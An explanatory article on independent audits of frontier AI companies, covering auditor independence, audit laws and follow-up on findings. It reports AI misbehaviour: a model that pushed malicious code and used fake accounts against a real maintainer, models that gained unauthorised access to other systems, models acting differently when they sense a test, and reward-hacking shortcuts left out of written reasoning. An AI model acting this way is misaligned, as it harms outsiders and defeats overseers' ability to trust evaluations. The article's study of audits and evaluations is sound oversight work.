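Most of the auditors in the proposal would work under contract to the company, which makes them second-party auditors, although the proposal calls them third parties. Its safeguards resemble those in financial auditing. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company, and other team members would have to disclose any they held. Audit firms could not depend heavily on one client, and people moving between an audit firm and an AI company would have to wait before working on that company's audits. Because experts are scarce, recent employees might still join an audit as specialists with a narrow task. At level 3, someone other than the auditee would have to provide the funding.

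Auditors would choose their own tests, and the company would not see them. If it refused access without a good reason, the auditors could draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal. A separate body would inspect the auditors' work.

Long engagements at level 3 risk making auditors more lenient, as factory inspectors tend to be with suppliers they have inspected before. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further by placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reported objections from two critics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects embedded auditors to make friends with the staff and then find it hard to criticise them.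 Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Both also distrust Anthropic's plan to keep the right to remove confidential material from published findings, although Amodei ruled out removing a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo nonetheless wants auditors to spend time with employees, because even a million documents are useless to auditors who cannot ask what they mean. A team based outside the company might get much of that access through regular interviews, with less risk of becoming friends with the employees.

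### Models that recognise a test

Even an independent auditor can get misleading results from a model that behaves differently when tested. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of AI models when some of the models acted against real people outside the test. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

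AISI then recreated the situation in simulations. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but their outputs more often included the claim that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models attacked less often. Training may have made them safer, or they may have behaved well because they detected a test.

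Suppose an older model attacks in 30 of 100 runs and never mentions a test. A newer model attacks in only 10 of 100 runs, but it mentions a test in 60 of them and never attacks in those. The overall attack rate has fallen by two-thirds, but the newer model still attacks in 10 of the 40 runs where it doesn't mention a test, a rate of 25%. Its behaviour when it believes the situation is real may therefore have changed little. Even the 25% is uncertain, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

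Believing that a situation is artificial can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. The July incident supports this advice, because the maintainer was a real person.

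Models may also behave differently depending on who is using them. Krywko describes an August study in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks and changed only the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to users who appeared to work for AI companies. An auditor who logs in with a company account might therefore see better behaviour than a customer would. Chiodo wants auditors to sample what models do when they do not seem to expect scrutiny. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use do not help auditors anticipate new problems. Auditors could use the samples to check whether a model behaves as it did in their tests, and use the tests to look for dangers that have not yet appeared in ordinary use.

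### A training mistake at Google

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors can read it for signs of trouble, but this works only if the reasoning mentions what the model is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task, such as writing a program that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers.

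The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, 1,000 shortcuts at the start would correspond to these totals at the end:

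| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

On this estimate, unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. Suspicious words fell much more, by 61%, perhaps because the model described its shortcuts more briefly or in different terms. An auditor who searched the reasoning for those words would have thought that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had risen by about a quarter.

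Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. The model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so although it shows what such a mistake can do, it can't be used to estimate how often companies make one.

The case also complicates the dispute about the newer Claude models. If training can teach a model to stop mentioning shortcuts, it might also teach a model to stop mentioning that it has recognised a test. A fall in such remarks therefore does not prove that models recognise fewer tests.

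### What training records would add

Suppose an auditor receives a finished model whose reasoning rarely includes shortcuts. The model may take few shortcuts, or it may have learned to leave them out of its reasoning. The auditor can partly distinguish these explanations by setting tasks where a shortcut leaves a trace in the answer, then checking whether the reasoning includes it. This output test is useful, but it would not show what caused any omissions, or whether the model also leaves out shortcuts that have no effect on the answer that an auditor could detect.

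To find the cause, the auditor needs the settings for each training run, a record of which text the rewards and penalties applied to, and saved versions of the model from different points in the run. The auditor could then check whether unmentioned shortcuts began to increase when the penalty began. Interviews would not be enough, because an engineer who did not know about the mistake could honestly have said that Google does not penalise written reasoning, since that is its policy. A level 1 auditor would have only such assurances, and a level 2 auditor might receive a sample of logs that left out the relevant run.

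Auditors may also need records from after the original training. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a page on the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026) notes that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model was released, because the test that measures the ability did not yet exist. If a company keeps old models available, auditors can run new tests on them and learn when a problem began.

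Companies can also overlook their own records, and preparing for outside scrutiny can reveal what they missed before the outsiders reach any conclusions. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering material for METR, staff found a missing set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident.

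Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. Anthropic found no other incident of similar severity. Auditors could test the scan by planting some known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it caught. They would learn more from this than from reading a random sample of the other 472 million, because such incidents are so rare. If they read 3,000 and found none, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 1,000 contained an incident, which still allows for up to 472,000.

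### What companies must do, and what they have promised

Illinois was the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier AI developers. It enacted the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

A federal audit requirement is still a proposal. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on 15 September 2026 that OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, including one that would make the largest AI companies submit their language models to independent audits. OpenAI had supported state laws on AI before, but never a federal requirement for outside assessment. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

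The nearest deadline comes from a voluntary agreement. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House in September. On 3 December, the White House published dates for what they had promised, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| By the end of | What each company should have done |
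|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | Engaged an outside auditor |
| December 2026 | Published a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Adopted minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 2027 | Convened independent board members to check compliance (a target only) |

The auditors have no set date by which they must finish. A company that signs a contract with an auditor on 31 December will have met its deadline, even if the auditor has not started work. The auditor may also have little to check at first, because the companies have another month to set minimum standards for their controls.

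The accord calls for auditors or evaluators to assess whether a company's controls work, which they might do by reading its procedures, trying to get past its safeguards, or both. CBS News describes the federal audits as reviews of the models themselves, which suggests more testing. The Illinois requirement applies to developers, so it could suit an audit of the whole company. These short descriptions don't specify how much testing, document review or interviewing an auditor must do. Under the voluntary accord, the contracts will largely determine that.

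The standard that auditors check against can narrow an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, do not cover harms such as emotional dependence. An auditor who checked only compliance with those laws could ignore how a chatbot responds to a lonely teenager.

### The critics' case

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, supports neither rejecting outside assessment outright nor mandating it hastily. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law on hiring audits, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' practices much.

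CDT's last warning points to a tension in the January proposal, which lists legal protection among the benefits of an audit because a company could use the result in court as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. That is fair if the auditors examined the danger that later caused harm. But if the company had negotiated a narrow scope, the audit could help it defend itself over a risk that nobody had checked. Publishing the scope and the level of assurance would let a court tell these cases apart.

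CDT also doubts that the available tests are good enough. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that assessors often struggle to measure what they intend to, cannot easily predict how people will use a general-purpose system, and disagree about which risks matter most. Interviews and records can help auditors choose better tests, but they do not remove these problems. For example, a company's staff may be as unsure as the auditors about what customers will do with a new model.

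Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, criticizes the White House accord more narrowly, for not defining who may carry out an assessment, what counts as independence or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai also argues that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have skills the other lacks. As an example of combining these skills, Desai cites a new product from an American accountants' association and the AI Underwriting Company that pairs a standard examination of a firm's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

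Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit if governments required qualifications like its own. Desai's interest does not weaken the point about whether the accord defines an auditor, because anyone can check that. But that interest is a reason for caution about the recommended remedy, because nobody has shown that accredited firms find more faults in frontier models than unaccredited researchers do.

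### Whether companies act on outside findings

The best evidence on what happens after an outside evaluation comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center study that Stephen Casper and three colleagues published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 reports on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers kept the 211 that described a possible safety hazard, as defined in the developers' own safety policies, in an identifiable company or model.

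Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86% may overstate the share of problems that companies ignored, because a company may fix a fault quietly or announce a safeguard without crediting the evaluator who prompted it. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites cases in which British and American government institutes found faults before a release and developers then corrected them. Such corrections may never be made public in enough detail for the study to count them. But even if companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 would remain,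 or 43% of all findings that posed a significant risk.

The study's strongest point is that outsiders cannot tell which half a given finding belongs to. Casper has long argued for deeper outside access, and the study recommends formally requiring companies to respond to findings, fix faults and let someone verify the repairs. These requirements would also produce better evidence, because quiet corrections would leave a record and ignored warnings would be easier to identify. The study does not compare evaluations that used only tests with those that also used documents or interviews, so it cannot show which kind companies are more likely to act on.

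The six companies could start supplying that record without waiting for a law. When their board committees meet in January, they could publish each finding their auditors have made by then, the company's response, and the date when someone other than the engineers who made the fix will test it.
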